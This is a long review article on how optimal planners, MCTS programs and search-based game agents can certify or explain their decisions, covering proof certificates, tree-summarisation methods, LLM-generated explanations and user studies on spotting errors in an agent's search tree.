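The checker has to confirm three things. First, the list must include the starting situation, with the van at the depot and nothing spent. Second, every drive from a listed situation must lead to another listed situation. For example, driving from A to the customer brings the total to at least 7, and driving from B brings it to at least 6. Third, the list must not include any situation where the van has reached the customer for less than 6. If all three hold, the van can never reach a situation outside the list, so no plan costs less than 6.

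The checker would reject a false claim, for example that the cheapest plan costs 7. To support that claim, the planner's list would have to put the customer at 7 or more, but then the drive from B would lead to a situation that is not on the list.

The certificates in Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, work in much the same way for tasks with no solution, but they don't need costs. Each certificate describes a set of states that contains the start state but no goal state, and has no action leading out of it.

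For a real task, the set may contain too many states to list, so the planner describes it with logical formulas. Dold and colleagues show how A*, a standard search algorithm for optimal planning, can generate most of the proof as it runs. A* extends partial plans in order of the cost so far plus a lower bound on the remaining cost. If the bound from A to the customer is 5, a route through A costs at least 7. The route through B costs 6, so A* never extends the plan beyond A.

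A* thus neglects branches too, but for a verifiable reason. The log must include a proof of the bound. If a programming error made the bound too high and caused A* to miss a better plan, no valid proof could exist, and the checker would reject whatever the planner supplied. MCTS has no equivalent proof. A branch may get few visits because of a low prior or bad luck, and neither proves that the branch is worse.

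Proofs catch errors in practice. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) describes an optimisation method that relies partly on other solvers. Proof logging revealed that Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, had wrongly claimed an optimal solution nine times, on four problems. Exact SCIP, a solver designed to avoid rounding errors, gave four wrong results.

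Writing a proof usually adds little to the running time, but checking it can take longer than solving the problem. In the same experiments, logging added a median of 10.7% to the running time, while checking took about six times as long as solving. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a median logging overhead of 19% for a solver that looks for the best solution when it can't satisfy every condition. For a tenth of the problems, solving took more than 4.6 times as long with logging as without it. Checking took a median of 43 times as long as solving. Fast checking was not a goal of either project.

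There is less evidence for planning itself. Eriksson and colleagues tested their unsolvability certificates in experiments and found the overhead tolerable and the checking feasible. Dold and colleagues show by analysis that logging slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided that logging the heuristic's part of the proof also slows the heuristic by at most a constant factor. Pattern databases, which look up precomputed distances in a simplified version of the task, meet that condition. For the other heuristic Dold and colleagues study, part of the proof takes work for every action, often in proportion to the number of variables in the task. They don't measure the overhead in practice. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, warn that certificates of unsolvability or optimality can be exponentially long in the worst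 case.

Even a short certificate is a poor explanation for most people. Chakraborti and colleagues say in their survey that certificates are not meant for end users, although they can help designers with debugging. Fox and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to turn an exhaustive search into a short, clear argument. A certificate also does not necessarily show how the planner searched, because another planner could have explored the van's roads in a different order and supplied the same list. An auditor can use the certificate to confirm that the planner's claim is true, but would need a separate log to find out what the planner examined and when.

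### What the proof takes for granted

A proof covers only the formulas given to the checker, so someone has to make sure that they describe the right task. Wang and Abdulaziz study tasks whose actions take time. They translate each task into a formalism that has good checking tools, so a certificate shows that the original task is unsolvable only if the translation is correct. They consider the translation too complex to trust without verification, so they prove it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

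Other projects leave part of this gap open. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) uses SAT proofs to show that no smaller program can do a given job. To save work, its formulas exclude some candidates based on a separate argument, and the paper acknowledges that the SAT proof does not certify that argument. *RPX* (2026) certifies how a mathematical model of an optimisation problem relates to a reformulation generated by AI agents. Its certificates don't cover whether the models match what someone asked for in ordinary language.

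Even with a perfect translation, the checker doesn't test whether the model is accurate. Suppose a new bypass has cut the cost of driving from A to the customer from 5 to 3, but nobody has updated the van's model. The route through A now costs 5, which is less than the planner's route, yet the checker would still accept the proof that nothing costs less than 6. A driver who asked "why not through A?" would get a restricted plan that costs 7, including 5 for the road from A to the customer. The planner would still be wrong, but a driver who knew about the bypass could see that the 5 was out of date.

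## How are search trees turned into answers for users?

MCTS cannot give users the kind of proof that an optimal planner can. Rerunning the search with a constraint is possible, but two runs on the same problem may build different trees and choose different moves. *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) therefore starts from the tree that produced the decision. It divides the work into choosing a few of the thousands of stored positions to show and summarising what lies below each one.

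Some programs explain moves in Connect Four and Breakthrough. If a user asks "why not this other move?", the program shows the line of play it expects after its own move and after the user's. It then compares how often the simulations below each move led to events that players care about, such as the capture of a particular piece. A player can understand that a move exposes a piece without knowing about visit counts. But someone has to choose the events for each game in advance.

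### Cutting the tree down

Bustin and Goldman take a search tree and return a smaller one. They measure how widely the tree spreads by its entropy, which is 0 if every visit followed a single line of play and grows as the search divides its visits more evenly. If the actions at a position received shares p₁, p₂, … of the visits, and the positions after them have entropies H₁, H₂, …, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + Σ pᵢ Hᵢ

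The first sum measures how evenly the search divided its visits at this position, and the second adds the spread of visits further down the tree. The program can update these values during backpropagation, since each simulation changes only the values at positions on its own path.

In the earlier example, moves A, B and C had 44, 52 and 4 visits, so the first sum is 1.20. If the positions after them have entropies of 2, 3 and 0, the second sum is 2.44 and the whole tree has an entropy of 3.64.

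To shrink the tree, Bustin and Goldman look for subtrees to remove so that what remains has the highest value of

entropy − β · log₂(number of possible actions) · number of nodes

The constant β sets the penalty for each node kept. Its highest value gives the original tree a score of 0. In the example, that makes the penalty about 0.036 per node, counting one node per simulation.

| Subtree removed | Entropy of the rest | Nodes left | Score |
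|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 100 | 0 |
| A | 3.16 | 56 | 1.12 |
| B | 2.25 | 48 | 0.50 |
| C | 3.54 | 96 | 0.04 |

The best cut removes A, which has the highest prior and is the move a user is most likely to ask about. It keeps C, which had four visits. If the entropies after A and B were swapped, the best cut would remove B, the move the program played. The formula favours parts of the tree where the search spread its visits, and has no term for the chosen move or the foil. A system that used it to answer contrastive questions would first have to protect both moves from being cut.

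The number of possible cuts doubles with every added node, so Bustin and Goldman use approximate algorithms that take the best available cut at each step. They tested four of these on 100-node trees from simulated driving on a curved highway and at a merging ramp. At the highest setting of β, the gains came mostly from removing nodes, and entropy fell by 30% even in the best case. At half that setting or less, some algorithms preserved the entropy or raised it slightly. They did not test the trees with readers, so it is unknown whether the smaller trees are easier to understand.

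Entropy is also hard to compare between moves because deeper subtrees accumulate more of it. Bustin and Goldman correct for this by estimating the entropy per step, but they can only calculate lower and upper bounds. If the ranges for two moves overlap, the tree doesn't support their suggested explanation that the algorithm is more confident after one move than the other.

Another proposal is to compare two trees. The simulated car plans once a second, so its new tree should resemble the part of the previous tree below the action it has just taken. If the car kept the previous tree and the two didn't match, it could tell its passenger that something unexpected has happened.

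### Checking a question against the tree

Even with a smaller tree, users must find the answer themselves. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that answers questions about paratransit, a transport service that picks up passengers on request. MCTS assigns each new passenger to a vehicle, and the system explains the assignment to a dispatcher.

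The dispatcher fills in a template, such as whether a certain passenger is likely to arrive late. The system translates the question into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. In this language, A means "on every branch", E "on at least one branch", G "at every point" and F "at some point". The question about lateness becomes

AG (estimated time ≤ requested drop-off time + allowed delay)

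which is true if the passenger is on schedule at every point on every branch. The system checks the formula at each node of the tree and puts the results into a second template.

A single late node makes the formula false, so the system also records the size of each delay. In one example, a passenger wants to arrive by 5:33 PM. According to the answer, the search simulated about 150 futures, and the vehicle arrives 19 to 27 minutes late in about 10% of cases, mainly because of about four other stops.

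The delays come from the tree. The 10% is a share of what the search examined, not the passenger's chance of being late, because MCTS examines promising options more often than others. The phrase about the primary reason is part of the template. The formula tests whether the passenger is late, not whether the stops caused the delay.

If the dispatcher asks why another vehicle didn't get the passenger, the system first checks hard constraints such as the number of seats. A vehicle with no free seat was never a valid choice, so this fully answers the question. If the vehicle meets every hard constraint, the system checks whether it would have been late. Lateness is a weaker reason, because the search maximises a reward that combines the number of passengers served with several measures of time. A vehicle that made one passenger late could still have had the higher reward.

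*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets users ask questions in their own words. A language model assigns each question to one of 26 types and writes the corresponding logical statement. Ordinary code then calculates the result from the search tree, using a number from one node, an average over many nodes or a comparison of two branches, depending on the question. A language model puts the result into words. For general questions about MCTS or the transport service, the system retrieves passages from a text of about 3,000 words.

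The researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers and scored the system with FactCC, an automatic measure of factual consistency. On a single attempt, the system scored 72% with a GPT model, compared with 42% for GPT-4o answering directly. With Llama 3.1, the score rose from 26% to 68%. Calculating the evidence in code helped a lot, but many answers still failed the measure. Some of those failures may be FactCC's mistakes, because it is also a trained model.

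### Getting more evidence from the search

Kowalski and colleagues change the search to store more data. Rules select the most informative statistics, and templates turn them into text.

A proven win gives the clearest explanation and is the closest that MCTS comes to a planner's certificate. In the Breakthrough position whose winning move had an average of only 0.46, the generated text states that the move leads to a proven win in two turns and lists the most probable moves that follow.

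Other statistics show how a move performs in general. One is the average result of every simulation in which the move occurred, whatever the position. Another is the same average for pairs of consecutive moves, which shows how good the move is as a reply. In a second Breakthrough position, the program used 5,146 of its 7,351 simulations on one move. That move's general average was 0.28, compared with 0.50 for an alternative, but its average as a reply was 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the alternative. A player could learn from this that the move is usually poor but works well here.

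However, it may not be why the program chose the move. Unlike the extra statistic in the Gomoku example, these two averages only guide the playouts, so they affect the choice indirectly. Kowalski and colleagues also warn that combining enhancements makes consistent descriptions harder to write, because each enhancement can drastically change the algorithm's behaviour.

The evidence for a move can come from an earlier turn. In one Connect Four sample, the data list no new simulations, yet the chosen move has 64 visits and a proven win. The program presumably found the win earlier and kept that part of the tree. A log of only the current turn's simulations would contain nothing to explain the move.

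### Which explanations people prefer

In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) asked people to rate explanations of moves in SameGame, where the player removes groups of same-coloured blocks from a board and scores (n − 2)² points for a group of n blocks. MCTS searched nine positions for 20 seconds each, and templates turned the results into nine types of explanation.

The types differed in two ways. Some used search statistics, such as the best score found after the move, while others described the board, for example by saying that the move creates larger groups. A third set used both. The explanations also covered either the move alone, the move and its alternatives, or the expected sequence of moves. For each type, the 22 participants saw why the program recommended one move and why it did not recommend another. Most were experts in AI but new to the game. They gave these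 average ratings for usefulness, out of 5:

| What the explanation covered | Statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| The move and its alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| The expected sequence | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

Participants understood the statistics fairly well, with average ratings between 3.27 and 3.64, but found them much less useful than descriptions of the board. Comparing the move with its alternatives also seemed to help. These results are tentative because each type of explanation used a different position, which may account for some of the differences.

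The preference for board features can make explanations unfaithful, because a template can mention a feature that had no effect on the search. Group size did affect the search here, since the playouts favour moves that build large groups.

Sironi and colleagues also included a deliberately deceptive explanation, which presented the recommended move's weaknesses as reasons to play it and another move's strengths as reasons not to play that other move. Participants rated this explanation 3.55 for understandability and 3.45 for usefulness. They rated four of the nine genuine types as less useful. Sironi and colleagues suspect that its length made it look thorough and distracted people from checking whether the reasons made sense.

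In a survey by An and colleagues, 82 people rated explanations of five routing decisions. They preferred generated text to a map and to a picture of the search tree on all four measures, including how well it helped them judge the planner's reliability. The text's advantage was larger among people who knew nothing about MCTS. But the survey recorded opinions, which deserve less weight because the SameGame study shows that people can give good ratings to an explanation that contradicts itself.

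### A language model reads the tree

The system of Lu and colleagues relies more heavily on a language model. It needs no logical formulas or templates written for a particular task. Llama 3.3 converts the user's question into a structured form that names the type of question and the state, action or path it concerns. The system then checks whether the saved tree has enough evidence and expands it if necessary. Finally, the language model writes an answer from the relevant statistics.

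Lu and colleagues tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent tries to reach a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent often moves in a different direction from the one it chose. They wrote 21 questions, each paired with a saved tree, and checked the steps separately.

| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| Identified the type of question | 18 of 21 |
| Identified the state | 20 of 21 |
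| Identified the action | 15 of 21 |
| Identified the path | 19 of 21 |
| Judged correctly whether the tree had enough evidence | 21 of 21 |
| Answer mentioned the agent's chosen action | 16 of 21 |
| Answer mentioned the risk | 19 of 21 |
| Answer mentioned the action the user asked about | 19 of 19 |
| Answer passed all three keyword checks | 15 of 21 |

The keyword counts come from the paper's results table, but the paper's text gives slightly different figures for two of them. Judging the evidence relies on hand-written rules and human involvement, so the perfect score on that step doesn't show that a language model can do it. The errors in identifying actions are more worrying, because a system that misreads the action can retrieve accurate statistics for the wrong branch, and the user may not notice.

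The keyword checks test whether an answer mentions the evidence, but not whether it reports the evidence correctly. For example, the paper includes a sample answer to a user who asks why the agent chose Left in state 6. According to the answer's prose, the agent rejected Down because of its high risk, 34.1%, but the data listed below give Down a risk of 78.4%. The list also gives Left a risk of 58.4%, so if the figure in the prose were correct, Down would have been much safer than Left.

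If the test used the standard four-by-four map, the rules of the game show that the 34.1% risk for Down is far too low. State 6 has holes to its left and right. The agent has a one-in-three chance of moving in its chosen direction and the same chance of slipping to each side. If it chooses Down, it therefore has a two-in-three chance of falling into a hole on the first step. The language model probably misreported a sound saved tree.

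On the same map, choosing Left leads to the hole on the left, the square above or the square below, each with a probability of one third. Choosing Right leads to the hole on the right or to the same two squares, again with equal probability. Unless the two holes carry different penalties, the actions are equally good. The recorded averages, −0.733 for Left and −0.761 for Right, differ only because of chance in the simulations. The answer nevertheless gives Right's lower average and its risk of 60.0% as reasons for rejecting it. A better answer would be that Left and Right are equivalent, and that heading for one hole is safer than walking between two.

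A program could catch the first error by comparing every number in the answer with the saved tree before the user sees it. The numbers in the second error match the data, so catching it would require an estimate of how much the averages might vary by chance, such as the confidence intervals that Baier and Kaisers use to decide whether one move is clearly better than another.

### What expanding a branch can explain

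Lu and colleagues' system runs more simulations from a move when the saved tree has too little evidence about it, a step they call targeted expansion. An and colleagues' 2024 system does the same when a dispatcher asks for more information about another vehicle.

Suppose a user asks why the program didn't play C in the earlier example. C had four visits and an average of 0.45, against 0.50 for B, the move the program played. To answer, the system runs 50 more simulations through C. If C's average falls to 0.30, C is probably worse than B. If it rises to 0.70, the program probably missed a better move.

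In both cases, the program passed over C mainly because of its low prior, which the saved tree already records. The new simulations can show whether rejecting C was a mistake, but not why the program rejected it.

Targeted expansion shows what the search would have found if it had looked at a particular part of the tree. Running the original search for longer would not have given quite the same result, because MCTS would have kept dividing its simulations among all three moves. If the averages had stayed the same, the original search would have needed about 2,200 simulations in total to give C the 54 visits it has after the expansion.

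The system must also keep the new simulations separate from the old ones. If it added them to the saved tree, C would have 54 visits and B would have 52, and anyone who opened the tree later would wonder why the program hadn't played its most visited move.

Baier and Kaisers use separate commands for questions about the finished search tree and questions that need more search. "Why not" uses only the finished tree. "Think about" runs extra simulations on a move and reports whether they change the recommendation, so the user can see that the answer comes from a new search. Another command repeats the search assuming the opponent will make a certain reply, much as a planner can re-plan with a constraint.

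They say none of their commands can answer why the search didn't explore a branch more deeply or at what point its leading option changed. If the tree stores priors, these can partly answer the first question, as they do for C. Answering the second requires a record of how the visits and averages changed during the search, which can't be recovered by expanding the tree later.

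## Can people find an agent's errors by reading its search tree?

A search tree might also help people notice errors in a program's reasoning, because it contains intermediate steps they can check. A team at Oregon State University tested this with an agent that plays Tug of War, a game the team built with the engine of the strategy game StarCraft II.

### The game and the agent

Each player in Tug of War has two bases, one in a top lane and one in a bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, both players decide what to buy without knowing the other's choice. Most purchases are buildings, and a player can build in only one lane at a time. Each building produces one unit per round, which walks down the lane and attacks whatever it meets. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the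 player with the weakest base loses.

Some consequences of these rules are easy to check. A base can lose health but never regain it, units need a building to produce them, and what happens in one lane doesn't affect the other.

Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe how the agent chooses its purchases. It has three learned parts:

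- The action ranker scores the possible purchases, of which there can be tens of thousands, so that the search can concentrate on the most promising.
- The transition model predicts the state of the game one round later, given what both players buy.
- The value function estimates the chance of winning from a state, broken down by how the game might end.

At each decision, the agent considers 20 purchases of its own and 10 by the enemy, and predicts the 200 states that could follow. From each of these states, it considers 5 more purchases of its own and 3 by the enemy, which gives 3,000 states two rounds ahead. The value function scores those states, and minimax passes the scores back up to the original 20 purchases.

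People can read the states in this tree. Each one lists the health of every base, the number of buildings, and how many units of each type are in each quarter of each lane. But the states are only predictions. The Tug of War agent learned from examples how the game develops, so its tree can contain states that are impossible under the rules. Every position in AlphaGo's tree is legal because AlphaGo applies the exact rules of Go.

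*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the full tree as a "sound and complete explanation" of the agent's decision-making. This is true of the minimax calculation, which anyone with the tree could repeat, but the tree doesn't explain why a network predicted nine marines rather than six.

Lam and colleagues propose that people can compare single steps with what they know about the game, even though they may not be able to follow the whole decision. They argue that perfect predictions and scores would produce perfect play, so bad play must come from errors in the learned parts.

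### What the developers found

Five people tried to find an agent's errors by reading its search tree, in sessions that lasted about four hours in total. Three were the main developers of the software, and two had designed the agent and its training. They collected 13 games that the agent had lost. Early decisions were unhelpful because the agent estimated about the same chance of winning for most purchases, so the group examined decisions just before the estimated chance of winning fell sharply and decisions where the estimates differed a lot between purchases.

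They found several predictions that broke the rules:

- A base had almost no health left at one decision and more health at the next.
- The enemy had two immortals but no building that could produce them.
- Both players built only in the top lane, yet the predicted number of marines in the bottom lane varied with what they bought.
- The agent's base had been reduced to about zero health, which should have ended the game, but the tree continued for another round and gave the agent some chance of winning.

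They also found two almost identical lines of play where the value function predicted a win in the top lane after one and in the bottom lane after the other. The rules allow this, but it is hard to believe.

The example of the destroyed base weakens the argument that bad play must come from the learned parts. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the code that builds the tree may have caused the error, since it could have treated the base's health as zero and stopped there. A reader can see that the tree is wrong without knowing which part of the program caused the error.

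The group then wrote a script to look for rising base health in every tree from six lost games. In four of the games, the script found the error just before the agent lost. Some of the predicted rises were larger than 10%.

This doesn't show that the error caused the defeats. Lam and colleagues give no comparable figure for games the agent won. They also suspect that the agent predicts badly when its bases are weak, because late in training it usually won and so rarely saw such states. An agent that is about to lose usually has weak bases, so the losing position may have caused the error.

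### Does a tree reveal more than a list of scores?

The Oregon State team had tried other kinds of explanation first. In one experiment, described in Dodge and colleagues' summary, 124 people watched an agent play a simpler game. They saw maps of what the agent was paying attention to, bars showing the rewards it predicted, both, or neither. Only people who saw both described how the agent worked significantly better than those who saw neither. The team suspected that people couldn't form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent model of the game, so they built an agent that searched using such a model.

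Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing the tree makes a difference in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. They recruited 22 students who knew strategy games but had not studied AI, and showed them all the same game played by the same agent. Half saw only the current state and a score for each purchase, which is all an agent without a search could show. The other half could also see the predicted states. The researchers then counted the statements in which people used the explanation.

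| Type of statement | Scores only | Search tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation about the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Report of an error, or of confusion | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

A tree gives people more to comment on, so they might make more statements without understanding the agent any better. The groups were also too small for a meaningful statistical comparison, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge.

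The content of the error reports is better evidence. All four reports from people who saw only scores were objections to the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend all its money. Some people with the tree made similar objections, but others pointed to predictions that turned out to be false. For example, one person wrote that the agent had wrongly predicted the number of marines, an error nobody could have found in a list of scores.

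A false prediction isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. One person noted that the agent had prepared for an attack in the bottom lane, but the attack came in the top lane. The enemy may have done something unlikely.

The tree also misled some readers. In an earlier study that gave 11 students paper diagrams, several were sure they could see the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two rounds ahead. Others asked where the chances of winning came from. The tree didn't show this, because those numbers are the direct output of the value function.

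Many people explored very little of the tree. Dodge and colleagues analysed screen recordings from 21 of the 22 students in the later study and found that 10 only panned and zoomed. These students saw only the parts of the tree that the designers had chosen to display at the start.

### Giving readers a procedure

In an article from Oregon State University, Alan Fern, one of the researchers, says that people who explored the tool in their own way had very mixed success. The team therefore gave them a procedure to follow. They adapted it from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for discussing training exercises. Mai, Khanna and colleagues, in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, first presented the new version, After-Action Review for AI. A facilitator runs the session and an assessor judges the agent, in seven steps:

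1. The facilitator explains the game and how the review will work.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The facilitator asks what should happen at the next decision.
4. The assessor watches the decision and describes what happened.
5. The assessor explains why it happened, with the help of the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor draws lessons from the decision, such as what the agent should have done differently.
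7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from the whole session.

Steps 3 to 6 are repeated for each decision. The assessor has to think about what the agent should do before seeing what it does, and so is less likely to accept its choice without question.

### The controlled experiment

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether the procedure helps people find errors. Their 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had no training in AI. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to use the review and 32 to work without it. All participants watched a replay of a game they knew the agent would lose, and looked for problems in the agent's reasoning at two decisions.

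Both groups saw the same part of the search tree, which covered 5 of the 20 purchases the agent had searched at each decision: the two best, the two worst and one from the middle. This part contained ten known errors, five at each decision. In one of these errors, the agent had four buildings producing marines in the top lane, but the tree predicted that 21 of its marines would be there.

The control group also did some of the review's steps. Both groups had a tutorial, predicted the agent's purchase and then described what it had bought. Only the review group had to say why the agent had made the purchase and what they would change, and then answer similar questions about each problem they found. The review group also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and could label each problem.

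| Average per person | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (credit earned per report) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The researchers gave separate credit for locating an error and for describing it, so these percentages include partly correct answers.

The review group reported about twice as many problems, which gave them more chances to find an error. But their reports were also more accurate, so the improvement didn't come only from reporting more. The evidence for the difference in accuracy is weaker (p = 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05).

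Khanna and colleagues also write that people with the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular error. That figure is an average odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The review group found about three times as many errors.

Their success rate was still low. The average person in the review group found the equivalent of just over two of the ten errors, and most reports earned no credit. Some of those reports were repeats, which earned no extra credit, rather than false alarms. Khanna and colleagues also think the two-hour sessions were too short.

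The experiment can't show which part of the review helped. The review group spent significantly more time on both decisions, so they may have found more errors partly because they looked longer. The labels may also have helped, since people who used labels about AI, counting or the game tended to score higher. But more careful people may both write better labels and find more errors.

Some of the successful readers checked the agent's predictions for inconsistencies, which they could do without knowing how a neural network works. One noticed that the tree showed only six marines when there should have been nine. Another saw that a base had low health in one state and full health in the next.

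However, the researchers had exaggerated nine of the ten errors, which all came from the agent's own predictions, because people in the pilot studies rarely noticed the subtler ones. For example, they edited the predicted state to produce the 21 marines. The one error they left unchanged was a single missing marine, and nobody in the control group found it.

The edited tree was no longer an accurate record of the agent's search. The experiment therefore shows that people can find conspicuous errors in a tree, but not how many of an agent's real errors they would find. The researchers had also selected branches that contained every error. In a real review, an error could be anywhere in the tree, or the tree might contain none.

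Both groups had the tree, so the experiment measures only the benefit of the review. All the evidence about the tree's benefit comes from the smaller comparison with a list of scores.

No other team appears to have published a replication. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) applies the same military format to teams of people and AI agents. Its tool plays videos of a mission from the human's and the agent's points of view, while a language model answers questions using written background and a timeline of events. The paper doesn't test whether people can find errors in a search tree. The evidence on that question comes from one university, one game and one type of agent.

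### Searching the trees with rules

The developers' script suggests that once a person has recognised one error, a computer can look for similar errors in every tree. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, built a tool for this. It stores the trees from a game in a database. Users write query rules describing things that should never or very rarely happen, and the tool finds every place where they do.

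This rule looks for an enemy base that regains health:

```
outputState.enemyHealthTop - inputState.enemyHealthTop > 5.0
```

The input state is the state before a round, and the output state is the agent's prediction for the end of that round. The rule matches if the health of the enemy's top base rises by more than five points. A base starts with 2,000 points, so the threshold leaves out trivial errors, such as a rise from 1,991 to 1,994.

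Some rules concern a single state, for example one that contains immortals but no building to produce them. Others test for symmetry. The two lanes follow the same rules, so swapping them in a state should also swap the agent's predictions. To check this, the tool has to run the networks on the swapped state, whereas the rule about base health uses only recorded evidence.

The developers applied several rules to one game that the agent had lost. The game had 29 decisions, and the trees contained 103,520 predicted transitions between states.

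| Impossible prediction | Matches | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy's top base regains health | 26,540 | Almost every decision after the first two |
| Agent's top base regains health | 2,403 | Five decisions |
| Enemy's bottom base loses health with no agent buildings in that lane | 6,311 | The first five decisions |
| Immortals appear without a building | 663 | Three decisions |
| Banelings appear without a building | 2 | The second decision |

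About a quarter of the predicted transitions broke the rule about the enemy's top base. Someone who saw only a few branches could have found an example, but would not have known how common the error was.

The counts can also suggest a cause. Of the 663 states with impossible immortals, 611 were in the tree for the last decision. The agent rarely buys immortals, so the developers think it may not have seen enough of them in training. It buys banelings more often and made the same error with them only twice.

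But the number of matches can overstate the number of separate mistakes. If the transition model predicts too little health for a base after one round, and its predictions for the following round are correct, the base's health will seem to rise in all of them. That one mistake produces up to 15 matches, all in transitions that come after it. A match shows that two states are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

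Lam and colleagues also gave the tool to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but didn't know the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules. They wrote 126, which the researchers divided into three groups:

- 98 were sound, meaning that a match always indicates an error.
- 12 described something that is usually but not always true, so a match is only a reason to look more closely.
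- 16 were wrong because the student had misunderstood the game.

About two-thirds of the 110 usable rules were not based on the examples the students had seen. One of the less certain rules was that if the agent has banelings and the enemy has not bought buildings for immortals, the enemy's base should lose health. These results show that newcomers can quickly write good rules. However, the study didn't measure how many distinct errors the rules found, and it had no group that looked for errors without the tool.

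A rule can find only the kind of error its author anticipated. Rules work best for impossible predictions and are much less useful for plausible ones that turn out to be wrong, such as an attack in the wrong lane. They also can't check a purchase that the action ranker discarded before the search. Nobody could write the rule about base health for a program that searches over latent states, because the numbers in those states have no assigned meaning.

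### Did the errors change the move?

Despite its errors, the agent in the query-rule study won 80% to 90% of its games against agents that don't search. If the lost game is at all typical, many of the impossible predictions must do little harm.

Minimax makes this possible. Suppose the agent is choosing between two purchases, and the enemy has three replies to each. The table gives the agent's estimated chance of winning after each reply.

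| Purchase | Chance of winning after each reply | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 75%, 90% | 60% |
| B | 50%, 70%, 80% | 50% |

The agent chooses A. If the 90% should have been 70%, the choice stays the same, because minimax uses only the lowest number in each row. If all six numbers are five points too high, A is still better. But if the 50% should have been 65%, the agent should have chosen B. A reader looking for large errors could easily miss this 15-point error, because it is smaller than the harmless 20-point one.

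Someone could test whether an error mattered by correcting the predicted state, repeating the search below it and checking whether the agent chose a different purchase. This would require new computation, and the correct prediction might be hard to determine. If a base seems to regain health, keeping its health at the previous level is a reasonable minimum correction, but there is no such simple correction for a wrongly predicted battle result.

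Neither Khanna and colleagues nor the two studies led by Lam report this kind of test. Their closest example is the destroyed base. Lam and colleagues explain that the value of the impossible extra round passed back up the tree, so a line that should have ended in defeat ranked above one that was arguably better. They don't show that the error changed what the agent bought, and they say the errors they found were not necessarily visible in the agent's choice of action.

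Finding the decision that lost a game is a separate task from finding errors in the agent's reasoning. *Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, extends the review to help people analyse failures in more complex environments. XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, the web page for a version of the team's tool, lists the two tasks as separate uses. To explain a defeat by an error in the tree, someone would have to find both the losing decision and the error, then show that correcting the error leads to a better purchase.

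Developers may not need to check whether an error affected the agent's choice. An error that made no difference to one purchase could change another when the scores are closer, so it may be worth fixing anyway. But an error that didn't affect the choice doesn't explain why the agent made a particular purchase.

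## How much of the decision stays hidden in the networks a search calls?

The Tug of War trees showed the agent's estimated chances of winning but not the reasons for them, because the estimates came directly from a neural network. Trees from AlphaZero and similar programs have the same limit. How much of a decision this leaves unexplained depends on how much the search changed the decision.

### Where the numbers in a tree come from

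*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the search in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method. One network supplies both the priors and the values, as in AlphaGo Zero. Its policy head produces the priors, and its value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela assigns exact scores to checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule without using the network.

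In the earlier example with three moves, the program played B, which had an average score of 0.50 over 52 simulations. One of those scores might be 0.62, because the network gave a position a 70% chance of a win, 22% of a draw and 8% of a loss, and 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. A reader can go from B's visit count to its average, from the average to this position, and from the position to the 70%. But the record doesn't show how the network arrived at the 70% in its forward pass. If the line had ended in checkmate instead, the rules of chess would explain the score completely.

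Modest errors in these outputs can change which move the program plays. Suppose the network had scored the positions after B lower by 0.10 on average, with the other averages unchanged. The selection rule would then have given A about 59 simulations, B 34 and C 7, and the program would have played A. A reader could not tell from either tree which set of scores was right.

The prior also comes from a forward pass, and it influences which positions the search examines. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a puzzle with a forced checkmate. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding it. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a wrong first move and only 7.4% followed the move that starts the mate. The policy head had given the wrong move a prior of 15.8% and the right one 7.4%.

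The priors account for only part of this imbalance. If the two moves had equal average values, the wrong one would have received about twice as many visits as the other, but it received more than twelve times as many. Most of the difference must therefore come from the value head's scores. The mating line includes a sacrifice that leaves the player behind in material, and Leela could not score the sacrifice as beneficial without calculating the whole mate.

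A prior also depends on earlier searches. Leela's policy head learns to predict how the search divided its visits among moves in games the program played against itself. If the network favours a move because similar moves did well in those searches, part of the reason is in the earlier trees, which are not included in the current one.

### Measuring what the search adds

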